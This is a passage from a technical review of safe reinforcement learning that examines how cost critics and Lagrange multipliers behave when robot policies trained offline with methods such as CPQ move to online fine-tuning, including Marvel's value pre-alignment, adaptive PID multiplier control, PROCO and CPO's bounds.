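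Here $\kappa$ is the largest average change allowed in the policy, measured by a standard distance between probability distributions, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from using the new policy for one action and the old policy afterward.

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\kappa=0.01$, the bound allows the cost to exceed the limit by up to 1,400 times $\epsilon$. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so with a discounted limit of 20 the bound is uninformative once $\epsilon$ is above about 0.06. Achiam and colleagues also describe an update that would keep the cost within the limit, but its steps would be too small to be practical.

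Later work has the same difficulty. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) derives bounds that loosen as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and notes that these bounds, like CPO's, ignore errors in estimating costs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* (2024) replaces the discount factor's effect with a term for how sharply the cost curve bends during the update. The result is closer to a per-episode limit, but it depends on a curvature that is unknown in advance.

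In practice, CPO keeps cost closer to the limit than its bound guarantees. On simulated robots including an ant and a humanoid, it kept cost near the limit through most of training, while a method with a gradually adjusted multiplier sometimes overshot. Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that approximation errors can still produce a policy above the limit, and they include a recovery step that only reduces cost. CPO also needs new episodes from the current policy for each update, so even if its first policy comes from logged data, that data does not guarantee that later policies will meet the limit.

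### Adding up the errors

If the agent runs 100 policies and each has a separate 95% certificate, the error probabilities add up to 500%, so there is no guarantee that all the certificates hold. To keep the total at 5%, each certificate must hold with probability 99.95%. The extra confidence widens the margin of error in Hoeffding's inequality by only about 60%. A robot that never stops learning can allow an error probability of 2.5% for its first policy, 1.25% for the next, and half as much for each policy after that, for a total of 5%.

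Reusing data is a more serious problem. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues point out that testing two policies on the same logs and accepting whichever passes can double the error rate, and an offline algorithm may compare thousands of policies. They therefore use a fifth of the data to choose one candidate and the rest to test it once. Their guarantee limits the error to $\delta$ in each round of improvement separately. They state a combined error of at most $2\delta$ for $k$ rounds, but adding the errors gives $k\delta$.

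The proofs for OptPess-LP and DOPE show that, with high probability, all estimates are within their error margins in every episode at once. This guarantee covers any policy the algorithm picks, so the policies don't need separate tests. The margins depend on the number of episodes only through a logarithm.

These probabilities account only for chance variation in the data. A polished floor, or a network that cannot represent the true costs, can invalidate all 100 certificates at once, and a smaller $\delta$ does not protect against that.

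## Cost estimates learned from logs and why they mislead online

The cost critic that SAC-Lag inherits from offline training has systematic errors, some of them deliberate. These errors are useful while the policy stays close to the logged data, but they cause problems once the agent has to explore.

### How CPQ makes unfamiliar actions costly

Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, designed CPQ for logs that mix safe and unsafe controllers. With such a log, limiting the cost predicted by a trained critic can conflict with keeping the policy close to the logged actions. If half the logged runs cross the boundary lines, a policy that resembles the log will cross them too. Deleting those runs removes the conflict, but also many of the highest rewards. CPQ drops the requirement to stay close and instead gives unfamiliar actions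 a high cost, so a single test on predicted cost excludes both dangerous and unfamiliar actions.

To recognise unfamiliar actions, CPQ first trains a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each logged action into a short code and reconstructs the action from the code and the state. Training pushes the codes of logged actions towards a standard bell curve, so a code far from that curve suggests an action unlike the logged ones. In each logged state, CPQ draws several actions from the current policy and flags those whose codes are too far from the curve. The autoencoder only sorts actions in the original algorithm, although Chen and colleagues describe it as generating the unfamiliar ones.

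CPQ then raises the estimated cost of the flagged actions. If $\tilde a$ is a flagged action and $\psi$ is an adjustable weight, the cost critic minimises the average of

$$\big(Q_c(s,a)-[\,c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a')\,]\big)^2-\psi\,Q_c(s,\tilde a).$$

The first term is the usual error on logged data. The second term lowers the total as the estimate for the flagged action rises, so training pushes that estimate up. CPQ increases $\psi$ until the average estimated cost of flagged actions reaches 1.5 times the limit, which is 30 for a limit of 20.

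The reward critic learns from a modified target:

$$r+\gamma\,\mathbf 1[\,Q_c(s',a')\le d\,]\,Q(s',a').$$

The policy maximises $\mathbf 1[Q_c(s,a)\le d]\,Q(s,a)$, where the indicator $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the predicted cost is within the limit and 0 otherwise. An action with a predicted cost above the limit therefore has a value of zero, both when the policy chooses an action and when the critic estimates the reward of earlier actions. Zero is the lowest possible value only if rewards are never negative, as Xu and colleagues assume. Some methods that Chen and colleagues tested in BallCircle ended with negative total rewards, so in such a task an excluded action can score higher than a permitted one.

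High costs can also spread to logged actions. Suppose the log contains a gentle push that had zero cost, but in the next state the current policy would choose a flagged hard push with an estimated cost of 30. The target for the gentle push is then $0+0.99\times 30=29.7$, which is also above the limit. The estimate should fall again once the policy abandons the hard push, but it may not recover fully before training ends. The autoencoder can also flag familiar actions by mistake. Xu and colleagues traced CPQ's costs sometimes being lower than the limit required to these errors.

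A large enough $\psi$ provably lifts the estimated cost of every flagged action above the limit. The proof assumes the behaviour policy has some chance, however small, of taking each flagged action. If the policy never takes one of them, the formula divides by zero for that action, and the estimate depends on how the neural network generalises.

The CPQ experiments used three simulated robots, with joint torque as the cost and a cost limit of 30. Half of each log came from an unsafe policy. CPQ stayed within the limit and earned more reward than the other methods that learned from the whole log. Torque gives a cost reading at nearly every step, and these logs contained plenty of unsafe behaviour. Many tasks in later work on online learning provide much less information about cost.

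### When most logged costs are zero

If the ball's logged episodes average 10 units of cost, 96% of their 250 steps incur none. Chen and colleagues plotted the states in the BallCircle data and found rewards spread evenly among them, while costs appeared only as isolated points or small clusters. A cost critic trained on such data predicts very low costs for most familiar actions. CPQ's penalty also raises the estimates for unfamiliar actions, whether or not those actions would incur high costs.

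CPQ can work despite this distortion because it only compares each estimate with the limit. An estimate of 30 excludes an action just as 3,000 would. But SAC-Lag subtracts $\lambda Q_c$ from the predicted reward, so the size of the estimate matters. With $\gamma=0.99$, a familiar action at the start of the ball's episode has a predicted cost of about 4, compared with 30 for a flagged one. If $\lambda=0.5$, SAC-Lag subtracts 2 from the value of the familiar action and 15 from that of the flagged one. A harmless hard push would need a predicted discounted reward 13 units higher to be valued equally.

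Xu and colleagues tried a policy update of this kind in preliminary experiments and found that it did not work well with the distorted cost critic, so CPQ uses the indicator instead. A warm start that passes CPQ's critics to SAC-Lag uses the kind of update they rejected.

### Warm starts that fail in opposite ways

Chen and colleagues tested such warm starts while developing their method, Marvel. They used ten tasks from Bullet Safety Gym and Safety Gymnasium, with a cost limit of 20 and five random seeds per experiment. They trained the offline policy and critics with CPQ on DSRL data, adding episodes from a random policy to vary the quality of the log. They then continued training online with SAC-Lag, collecting three episodes for each policy update.

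The table gives average reward and cost for the six tasks in the paper's main comparison. In the ball and car tasks, the first checkpoint came after 100 updates (300 live episodes) and training ended after 500 updates. In AntCircle and HalfCheetah, the first checkpoint came after 800 updates and training ended after 4,000.

| Task | Offline policy, reward / cost | Warm start, first checkpoint | Warm start, end |
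|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 166.0 / 11.0 | 54.7 / 0.0 | 176.6 / 18.5 |
| BallRun | 262.0 / 3.0 | 346.3 / 22.1 | 132.2 / 23.0 |
| CarCircle | 265.0 / 14.0 | 73.2 / 71.1 | 141.6 / 24.1 |
| CarRun | 544.0 / 72.0 | 383.9 / 64.4 | 391.4 / 16.9 |
| AntCircle | 4.0 / 39.0 | 1.1 / 0.0 | 1.3 / 0.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 113.0 / 17.0 | 1695.9 / 180.5 | 974.1 / 15.4 |

In BallCircle and AntCircle, the robot became so cautious that its cost fell to zero and it lost most of its offline reward. In the other four tasks, cost was above the limit at the first checkpoint. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, earned 15 times its offline reward at nine times the permitted cost. CarCircle earned much less reward than its offline policy, at five times the cost. CarRun's offline policy was already far above the limit before online training began.

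The diagnosis that critics predict almost no cost for familiar actions and high cost for unfamiliar ones fits the cautious results best. The overshoots could come from the low predictions for familiar actions, which give a robot little incentive to slow down.

A second set of warm starts used BEAR with a Lagrange multiplier as the offline method instead. BEAR keeps the policy close to the logged actions and doesn't raise the estimated cost of unfamiliar ones. In BallCircle, its offline policy had a cost of 19. After the warm start, the cost was 101.9 at the first checkpoint and still 100.0 at the end. The task, limit and online algorithm were the same as before, so changing the offline method alone turned excessive caution into a large violation.

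It's less clear that the cost critic caused the caution in BallCircle, though Chen and colleagues suggest it did. They started the multiplier $\lambda$ at zero in the plain warm start, and the offline policy's average cost of 11 was unlikely to make SAC-Lag raise it much. While $\lambda$ is zero, the cost critic's predictions have no effect on the policy.

The reward critic is a more likely direct cause. CPQ trained it to count no reward after any action with a high predicted cost, so it already contained the cost critic's errors when live learning began. SAC-Lag then used its output as an ordinary reward estimate. If so, the problem still begins with exaggerated costs, but correcting the cost critic alone would not solve it.

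### Re-estimating the critics before the first live episode

Marvel's remedy for the critics is value pre-alignment, which takes place after offline training and before the robot acts. The policy $\pi_0$ stays frozen, so nothing it learned from the logs is lost. Both critics start from their CPQ versions and train again on the same logs, but without the penalty on flagged actions or the indicator in the reward target. This is a form of Le and colleagues' fitted Q evaluation. The new target for the cost critic is

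$$c+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{a'\sim\pi_0}\big[\,Q_c(s',a')-\alpha_c\log\pi_0(a'\,|\,s')\,\big].$$

The reward critic uses the same formula with $r$ in place of $c$ and its own coefficient $\alpha$.

The estimate for the gentle push is easy to correct because the log records the state it led to. The target now uses the ordinary estimated cost of the action the frozen policy would take in that state. If the robot would continue safely, the estimate falls from 29.7 towards zero. The log has no record of the hard push, so its estimate changes only as a side effect of training the network on other actions.

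Chen and colleagues measured the effect of alignment with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They compared the critics' ranking of state-action pairs with a ranking by the totals measured in the simulator. For pairs from the BallCircle log, alignment raised the cost critic's correlation from 0.17 to 0.83 and the reward critic's from −0.39 to 0.83. The negative correlation means that the reward critic tended to rank better actions lower before alignment, which supports the idea that it was misleading the policy.

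The improvement was smaller for randomly chosen pairs, which matter most for live learning because many of them are probably absent from the log. On these pairs, the cost critic's correlation reached only 0.36 in BallCircle and 0.13 in CarRun. Rank correlation also does not measure scale. A critic that predicts exactly one tenth of every cost scores a perfect 1, although the policy would then need a multiplier ten times as large. Chen and colleagues argue that relative rankings matter more than absolute values for updating a policy. That is reasonable when there is only a reward critic, but SAC-Lag weighs cost against reward, so the scale matters too.

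### What the error bound covers

Chen and colleagues also bound the error after $K$ rounds of alignment. With high probability,

$$\lVert Q_{c,K}-\hat Q_c\rVert\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt{C\,\epsilon}}{1-\gamma}+\gamma^K\,\lVert Q_{c,0}-\hat Q_c\rVert .$$

Here $Q_{c,0}$ is the critic that CPQ produced and $\hat Q_c$ is the exact answer for the frozen policy, including the entropy term. The second part of the bound is the remaining distortion from CPQ. With $\gamma=0.99$, it falls to 1% of its original size after about 460 rounds. The first part does not shrink with more rounds. It depends on $\epsilon$, which decreases with more logged data and increases when the network fits the targets poorly.

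The constant $C$ expresses the coverage assumption. It resembles Le and colleagues' coverage constant $\beta$, but the assumption is weaker because it concerns only the frozen policy. If the policy spends 10% of its steps on a push that makes up 0.1% of the log, $C$ is at least 100 and the first part of the bound is at least ten times as large as with perfect coverage. The assumption still fails if the frozen policy ever does something the log lacks.

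Even when the assumption holds, the bound does little to limit the error on new actions. The double bars denote a root-mean-square error, weighted by how often the frozen policy visits each state and action. If a push makes up one in 10,000 of the policy's steps, the error on that push can be 100 times the bound, and if the policy never makes the push, the error has no limit. The bound also applies only to the starting policy, and the robot follows a different policy after the first live update.

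Chen and colleagues found that the aligned critics tended to be too optimistic about unfamiliar actions. They consider this helpful early in fine-tuning because it encourages exploration. That may be right for reward, since a disappointing action only wastes an episode. But if the critic underestimates the cost of a hard push, the robot learns the true cost by leaving the safe zone.

### What the entropy term does to the cost estimate

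The term with $\alpha_c$ is unusual, because a policy's randomness is not a cost. Chen and colleagues describe its effect inconsistently. In one place they say it raises both reward and cost estimates where the policy is uncertain. In another they call the aligned estimates optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost, and elsewhere optimistic about both.

The formula settles most of this. Averaged over the policy's actions, $-\log\pi_0(a'|s')$ is the entropy of the policy in state $s'$, a measure of how widely its actions vary. Following the target through all later steps gives

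$$\hat Q_c(s,a)=Q_c^{\pi_0}(s,a)+\alpha_c\sum_{t\ge 1}\gamma^t\,\mathbb E[H_t],$$

where $Q_c^{\pi_0}$ is the policy's true expected cost from that state and action, and $H_t$ is the entropy $t$ steps later. Entropy can be negative when actions are continuous, and Chen and colleagues say that it is typically a negative single-digit number. With $H_t=-5$ and their value $\alpha_c=0.0005$, the sum is about $-0.25$. The term therefore makes the cost estimate a quarter of a unit too low, which is slightly optimistic. It also lowers the reward estimate, by about half a unit, because $\alpha=0.001$.

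Entropy changes which action the policy favours only when it differs between actions, because a shift that is the same for every action leaves their ranking unchanged. An action that leads to states where the policy is more random receives a higher reward estimate and a higher cost estimate, so the first description is correct in this relative sense. The net effect on the actor's objective is proportional to $\alpha-\lambda\alpha_c$, which is positive for any multiplier $\lambda$ below 2, so the policy slightly favours those states. The entropy of the current action does not appear in the sum, so the term does not directly favour an unfamiliar push.

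Adding the entropy term raised the final reward in BallCircle from 511.3 to 603.9, although its effects look too small to matter much. If entropy is one unit higher at every future step, the reward estimate increases by only 0.1, while the best BallCircle policies earn about 3 units of reward per step. The benefit may come from giving SAC-Lag a critic closer to the form it uses, because SAC-Lag's reward target contains a similar term with a coefficient five times as large. Chance may also have contributed, since the comparison in that table covers a single task.

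### Which corrections helped

The same experiment on BallCircle shows what happens when alignment omits one of the critics. In every version, Marvel's adaptive controller set the multiplier.

| What alignment changed | Final reward | Final cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both critics, with entropy term | 603.9 | 19.8 |
| Both critics, without entropy term | 511.3 | 16.9 |
| Reward critic only | 364.7 | 11.2 |
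| Cost critic only | 64.1 | 5.3 |
| Two new critics, with entropy term | 1.2 | 51.0 |

Aligning only the cost critic left the robot almost as cautious as the plain warm start had been at its first checkpoint, while aligning only the reward critic gave more than five times the reward. This is consistent with CPQ's exaggerated costs holding back the policy mainly through the reward critic. But when Chen and colleagues aligned the reward critic alone in other tasks, training became unstable, and in CarRun the cost rose sharply above the limit.

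The last row of the table suggests that the distorted critics still contain useful information. Chen and colleagues replaced both critics with new networks, trained them on the logs during the alignment phase, and ended with almost no reward and a cost of 51. They attribute this partly to the small number of alignment steps, which may not be enough to learn good estimates from scratch.

In *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion for tasks without a cost limit. They trained only a policy offline, by imitating the logged actions. Before live learning, they trained a new critic on the logs for 0.5% of the total training steps. On simulated robot-manipulation tasks, this matched or beat the usual approach of keeping the offline critic. With one algorithm, success on a set of puzzle tasks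 rose from under 40% to about 70%.

Li and colleagues let the policy change during the warm-up, while Marvel keeps it frozen. Li and colleagues also use logs of mostly failed or mediocre attempts, which they think make an offline critic too pessimistic, so discarding it removes a harmful bias. A poor reward critic does limited damage in their tasks because a failed attempt has no separate cost. With a cost limit, the robot commits real violations while a new critic is still learning.

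Yu and colleagues' method, RBGA, avoids the inherited bias in another way, by training its cost estimator from live experience and independently of the offline policy. This removes CPQ's distortion, but the estimator has had the least training in the first live episodes, when an accurate estimate would be most useful.

Chen and colleagues also trained a policy to imitate the whole log, estimated that policy's rewards and costs, and used the resulting critics to start live learning. Costs stayed above the limit even with Marvel's multiplier control. The researchers attribute this to the policy, which had copied the log's unsafe actions along with the safe ones.

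### New violations after the pessimism is gone

Alignment makes the critics more accurate for the starting policy, but it also removes the penalty that kept the robot away from unfamiliar actions. Marvel relies on its multiplier control to compensate for that loss. When Chen and colleagues combined alignment with ordinary dual ascent, costs took much longer to fall. They acknowledge that even with the full method, costs can spike at the start of fine-tuning.

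Marvel did well at both the first and final checkpoints, with an average cost at or below 20 in all six tasks. In HalfCheetah, where the plain warm start had reached 180.5, Marvel's cost at the first checkpoint was 19.2. In BallCircle it was also 19.2, with more than ten times the warm start's reward. But the first checkpoint in BallCircle came after 300 live episodes, so these figures do not show how much harm the robot did before then.

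A possible compromise is to improve the policy with the corrected critics and keep a pessimistic cost critic to reject risky actions before the robot performs them.

### Logs with almost no violations

Re-estimation can use only the costs in the log. Many real logs have almost none, because an operator stops the robot when it is about to hit something. The last recorded state is safe, although the robot may have been moving too fast to avoid the collision by itself. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, call such states safe but infeasible. A cost critic trained on the log would give them a cost of zero.

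PROCO, a method by Xue and colleagues, adds the missing knowledge from a written description of the safety rule. A large language model turns the description into a short program that labels each state as safe or unsafe. The model is told to count states close to a violation as unsafe. Xue and colleagues check the program against 100 real unsafe samples, all of which it should label as unsafe. It should also label 10% to 30% of the safe logged states as unsafe. If it doesn't, the language model receives feedback and tries again.

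In one task, a robot must push a box without coming within 0.3 metres of a hazard. The first program labelled only 2% of the safe states as unsafe, and the second labelled 40%. The third program set the boundary at 0.45 metres.

PROCO also trains several networks on the log to predict the next state. It uses them to simulate one step of the policy from logged states, with random noise added, and keeps the steps that the program labels as violations. These simulated violations help train a critic that predicts the worst future violation instead of the sum of all future costs. Because this critic takes a maximum, a long series of harmless steps doesn't dilute the effect of one collision on its estimate.

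Xue and colleagues removed all unsafe data from the training logs for 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, then tested PROCO in combination with several existing offline methods. One of these, FISOR, already distinguishes states where the agent can still avoid violations. Its normalised cost, which counts as safe at 1 or less, averaged 10.70 without PROCO and 0.60 with it. Adding PROCO increased the number of tasks in which FISOR was safe from none to 15, but reduced its normalised reward from 0.50 to 0.14.

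CPQ did worse, with an average cost of 17.58 on the safe-only logs, although it raises the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions. PROCO reduced this to 4.33, and CPQ was then safe in four tasks instead of one. CPQ's penalty is evidently a poor substitute for examples of real violations. The penalty depends on whether an action resembles those in the log, and a familiar action can still lead to a collision a few steps later.

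The accuracy of the simulated steps also depends on the networks that predict them. When Xue and colleagues simulated five steps ahead instead of one, the average cost of FISOR with PROCO rose from 0.60 to 4.41. Most of the increase came from the navigation tasks, where the next state is harder to predict.

The earlier argument about two worlds with the same logs applies only partly to PROCO, because its safety rule comes from outside the log. Under this rule, leaving the zone is unsafe even if no logged run left it. But the networks that predict where a hard push sends the ball still learn from the log. If no logged run contains such a push, their prediction is a guess. The method also requires observations that contain whatever the rule refers to, and it does not yet work with camera images.

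Xue and colleagues evaluated offline policies without any live fine-tuning, so it is unknown how much PROCO would reduce violations during the transition. Passing its cost labels directly to SAC-Lag would create a new mismatch. If the program labels 10% to 30% of safe states as unsafe, a safe 250-step episode has an apparent cost of 25 to 75. With a limit of 20, SAC-Lag would keep raising the multiplier even though the robot had violated no constraint.

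## Setting the weight on cost when online learning begins

With accurate critics, SAC-Lag can predict an action's reward and cost, but it needs a weight to compare them. This weight, the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, needs a starting value before the first live episode. *CSPO* (2026) tested different starting values for PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. Large values often made the policy too cautious, while small ones could cause long constraint violations or swings in cost.

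### The multiplier as an exchange rate

SAC-Lag values an action at $Q-\lambda Q_c$, so $\lambda$ is the amount of predicted reward that offsets one unit of predicted cost. Suppose the hard push has a predicted reward 4 units higher than the gentle push and a predicted cost 5 units higher. The robot then chooses the hard push whenever $\lambda$ is below 0.8. This break-even value rises to 1.6 if the cost critic predicts only half of the difference in cost, or if an engineer doubles every reward. A value of $\lambda$ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the two critics it is used with.

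Suitable values also differ between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 on agents that adapt to new tasks without retraining. The largest multiplier that kept reward above 75% of its unpenalised level was 10 for a simulated car and 30 for a simpler point robot, even though both had to reach goals in the same kind of environment.

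The offline and online multipliers differ most when the algorithm changes. In BallCircle, Chen and colleagues obtained a multiplier of about 1,500 from offline training with BEAR-Lag, the version of BEAR with a multiplier. During fine-tuning, SAC-Lag needed only about 0.65. They call this difference the Lagrange multiplier mismatch and conclude that the offline value is unusable online.

A value of 1,500 is too high to be the true exchange rate between reward and cost on this task. At the solution of the constrained problem, $\lambda$ is roughly the extra reward that the best policy could earn if the cost limit rose by one unit. Suppose the best BallCircle policy earns 1,000 per episode, well above Marvel's 600, and a policy with no cost earns nothing. Raising the limit from 0 to 20 then adds at most 1,000 units of reward, an average of 50 per unit of cost. If the learner may randomise over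 policies, each further unit of cost adds no more reward than the one before, so the rate at the limit is no higher than 50.

The weight learned offline may instead reflect accumulated error. If the critic's cost estimate stays 15 above the limit for 100,000 updates, a step size of 0.001 raises the weight by 1,500. Offline training has no live episodes to correct the estimate, so the weight keeps growing.

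The offline policy doesn't determine a suitable multiplier either. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, for a fixed policy, the exact minimiser jumps from zero to its highest allowed value as cost crosses the limit. The offline policy in BallCircle had a cost of 11, so its exact multiplier is zero, yet Chen and colleagues found that 0.65 worked well. The useful value depends on how the policy will change once online learning starts, and the logs contain little information about that.

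### How long dual ascent takes

Dual ascent is the usual rule for updating the multiplier $\lambda$. At update $t$, it adds $\eta\,(C_t-d)$ to $\lambda$, where $C_t$ is the latest average episode cost, and sets $\lambda$ to zero if the result is negative.

Suppose live learning starts with $\lambda=0$, and every episode has a cost of 90 against a limit of 20. With a step size of $\eta=0.001$, each update adds 0.07, so $\lambda$ passes 0.65 at the tenth update. Marvel runs three episodes per update, so by then the robot has run 30 episodes and accumulated an excess cost of 2,100, three times that of the early-spike run.

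The delay is much longer with Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so a steady excess of 70 moves $\lambda$ no faster than a steady excess of 7. At a learning rate of 0.001, each update adds about 0.001 to $\lambda$. Reaching 0.65 therefore takes about 650 updates, or 1,950 episodes, whereas Marvel's whole BallCircle run lasts only 500 updates.

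Adam is also slow to change the direction of $\lambda$, because it averages recent gradients. If the cost drops to 5 below the limit after a long period at 70 above it, the average stays positive, and $\lambda$ keeps rising for about 25 more updates with Adam's usual settings.

A different problem with plain dual ascent is that it overshoots. In the first example, suppose the cost starts falling after ten updates, dropping by 7 per update until it reaches 20. It is above the limit for nearly all of that time, so $\lambda$ keeps rising, to about 1.02. If the cost then settles at 10, $\lambda$ takes another 37 updates to return to 0.65. Meanwhile, the robot is more cautious than the limit requires.

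A large step can work if its size suits the task. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* sets the step size to the largest usable multiplier for the task, and $\lambda$ peaked within the first three episodes in four of the five environments. But finding that value required a sweep over training tasks, which a robot with only logs does not have.

Large steps also make $\lambda$ more sensitive to chance. A robot running the rare-skid policy has an 88% chance of completing three episodes without a skid, in which case $\lambda$ falls. If one of the three episodes contains a skid, the average cost is 83 and $\lambda$ jumps, although the policy hasn't changed.

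### Proportional, integral and derivative control

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised the overshoot as a problem known from control engineering. Dual ascent is integral control, because $\lambda$ is a running sum of past excesses of cost over its limit. When cost and $\lambda$ oscillate, $\lambda$ peaks a quarter of a cycle after cost does. Stooke and colleagues added a proportional and a derivative term to the sum, which gives PID control.

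The proportional term depends only on the current excess of cost over the limit. With a gain of 0.005 and a limit of 20, a cost of 90 immediately adds 0.35 to $\lambda$, and this addition disappears once the cost is back at 20. The integral term is still necessary, because a robot exactly at its limit has no excess but usually needs a positive $\lambda$ to stay there. The derivative term depends on how fast the cost is rising, so it can raise $\lambda$ while the cost is still below the limit.

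To show why the proportional term helps, Stooke and colleagues treat learning as the motion of an object. Let $x$ be the policy's parameters and $g$ the amount by which cost exceeds the limit. With a proportional term of strength $\beta$ and an integral term of strength $\alpha$, the parameters follow

$$\ddot x+\big(A+\beta\,\nabla g\,\nabla g^{\top}\big)\,\dot x+\alpha\,g\,\nabla g=0 .$$

The last part pulls the policy back to the limit like a spring. The matrix $A$ is the friction the problem already has, and the $\beta$ part adds friction against changes in cost. This added friction is never negative, so it can damp the swings. However, they warn that the derivative term may be prone to instability.

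In one Safety Gym task with a limit of 200, cost oscillated throughout training under the ordinary multiplier. PID control damped the oscillations and greatly reduced violations. But *Saute RL* (2022) later found no significant difference between PID and an ordinary multiplier, even after considerable tuning. In a car navigation task, PID lowered the mean cost during training from 16.7 to 13.7 but raised the 99th percentile from 64 to 83.

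*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces PID with a controller that also estimates and compensates for disturbances to the cost. Dual ascent and PID are special cases of the controller's formula. The paper's tests are also all in simulation.

### Marvel's adaptive gains

Chen and colleagues adapted PID control for fine-tuning, when costs may rise sharply and then settle near the limit. Let $e_t=C_t-d$ be the latest excess, which is negative if cost is below the limit. Marvel sets

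$$\lambda_t=\max\big(0,\;K_p\,\tilde e_t+I_t+K_d\,D_t\big),\qquad I_t=\max(0,\;I_{t-1}+K_i\,e_t).$$

$\tilde e_t$ is a smoothed version of the excess, and $D_t$ is the rise in smoothed cost over a short window, or zero if smoothed cost has fallen. Smoothing makes $\lambda$ less sensitive to one unlucky episode but delays its response. If each new value counts for 10% of the smoothed one, the smoothed value takes seven updates to reflect half of a sudden jump in cost.

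After each update, Marvel also changes the gains. If $\bar c_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of recent smoothed costs, then

$$K_p\leftarrow K_p\Big(1+0.05\,\frac{\bar c_t-d}{\bar c_t}\Big),\qquad K_d\leftarrow K_d\Big(1+0.05\,\frac{\sigma_t}{\bar c_t}\Big),$$

and $K_i$ follows the same rule as $K_p$. The proportional and integral gains grow when recent cost is above the limit and shrink when it is below. The derivative gain grows faster when cost is erratic, and it never shrinks. Each gain stays between a tenth of its initial value and ten times that value.

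The published initial gains are 0.0001 for $K_p$ and 0.00001 for the other two. Suppose $I_{t-1}=0$, both the latest and the smoothed excess are 70, and smoothed cost has risen by 30 over the window. Then

$$\lambda_t=0.007+0.0007+0.0003=0.008 .$$

If the recent mean is 80 and the standard deviation 12, $K_p$ and $K_i$ then grow by 3.75% and $K_d$ by 0.75%.

If cost stayed at 90 and $\lambda$ changed once per policy update, $\lambda$ would take about 120 updates to reach 0.65 with these gains. Plain dual ascent would take 93 at the multiplier learning rate of 0.0001 that Chen and colleagues list. Yet they report near-optimal performance in BallCircle after 20 updates. Their code may update $\lambda$ several times per policy update, or the cost may fall mostly for other reasons, such as better critics.

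The rule for $K_p$ and $K_i$ also weakens the controller's response to the first spike in cost if online learning starts with low cost, because the gains can grow by at most 5% per update but shrink much faster when cost is low. The offline policy in BallRun had a cost of 3, at which both gains would fall to their minimum in seven updates. If the robot then began exploring and its cost jumped to 90, the gains would take about 60 updates to return to their initial values.

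### Testing the controller and the critics separately

Chen and colleagues tested several combinations of multiplier control and value pre-alignment, their re-estimation of the critics before live learning.

| Critics re-estimated? | Multiplier | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Dual ascent from 0 | Large violations, slow to settle |
| Yes | Dual ascent from a good value | Cost under control |
| Yes | PID, fixed gains | Mean cost near the limit, but frequent large violations |
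| Yes | PID, adaptive gains | Fastest and most stable |
| No | Dual ascent from a good value | Better than from 0, still well short of Marvel |
| No | PID, adaptive gains | Similar to the plain warm start |

The good starting values were 0.65 in BallCircle and 0.5 in CarRun. Chen and colleagues found them by trial and error and know of no theory that reliably predicts them. This search is harmless in a simulator, but on a real robot, finding out which values are too low would require violating the safety constraints.

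The last two rows show that a better multiplier can't make up for bad critics. CPQ's reward critic tends to rank good actions below poor ones, and changing the weight on cost doesn't correct that ranking.

It is harder to say how much the form of the controller matters. If dual ascent used Adam at the listed learning rate of 0.0001, $\lambda$ could rise by only about 0.05 in 500 updates, and almost any controller would do better. A fair comparison would tune the step size of dual ascent as carefully as the PID gains. The comparison between fixed and adaptive gains is more convincing because both start from the same formula. Chen and colleagues also tried PID gains that a standard software library had tuned for SAC-Lag. Performance dropped considerably in their set-up, and adapting the gains recovered some of the loss.

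Marvel outperforms the plain warm start, but this comparison doesn't isolate the controller's effect either, because Chen and colleagues state in one place that every baseline used adaptive PID and in another that the warm start did not.

### Feedback comes after the harm

Any rule that sets $\lambda$ from measured cost can respond only after the robot has incurred that cost. With three episodes per update, the first three run under the initial policy regardless of the controller's gains. Even a perfect $\lambda$ then changes the policy only through small gradient steps. If the costs are collisions, the controller may reduce the number of crashes, but it can't prevent the first one.

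The derivative term is supposed to react early to rising cost, but it is too weak with Marvel's published gains. Suppose smoothed cost rises from 5 to 15, still below the limit of 20. The derivative term adds 0.0001, but the proportional term subtracts 0.0005 because cost is 5 below the limit, so the multiplier stays at zero.

The cost critic predicts cost before the robot acts, and $\lambda$ only sets how much weight those predictions get. If the critic correctly predicts a high cost for the hard push and $\lambda$ is already positive, the policy can learn to avoid the push without trying it. Starting $\lambda$ at zero is therefore a poor choice where violations do lasting harm, because the critic's predictions then have no effect on the policy. Starting too high is usually less harmful. From $\lambda=2$, with no cost and a step size of 0.001, dual ascent brings $\lambda$ back to 0.65 in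 68 updates. The robot loses some reward over about 200 episodes but breaks nothing. Marvel's controller could also start with a higher weight if its integral term began at a positive value.

This only works for costs the critic can predict. If it predicts zero cost for a dangerous push, no value of $\lambda$ will discourage that push, and Marvel's re-estimated critics tended to be too optimistic about such unfamiliar actions. So the objection still holds the first time the agent meets a danger the critic didn't predict.

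The delay after that first encounter can be shorter than a whole batch of episodes. Yu and colleagues' method tracks the episode's remaining budget, so an early collision can change the robot's behaviour within the same episode, before any update to $\lambda$.

### When the cost critic misleads the multiplier

Marvel updates $\lambda$ from measured episode costs. Some algorithms use the cost critic's estimate instead, so a small error in the estimate can push $\lambda$ the wrong way. If the true cost is 22, the estimate is 18 and the limit is 20, $\lambda$ falls when it should rise. Wu, Tang and colleagues point out in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that the cost estimate must be accurate in absolute terms because it is compared with a fixed limit, whereas a reward estimate only needs to rank actions correctly.

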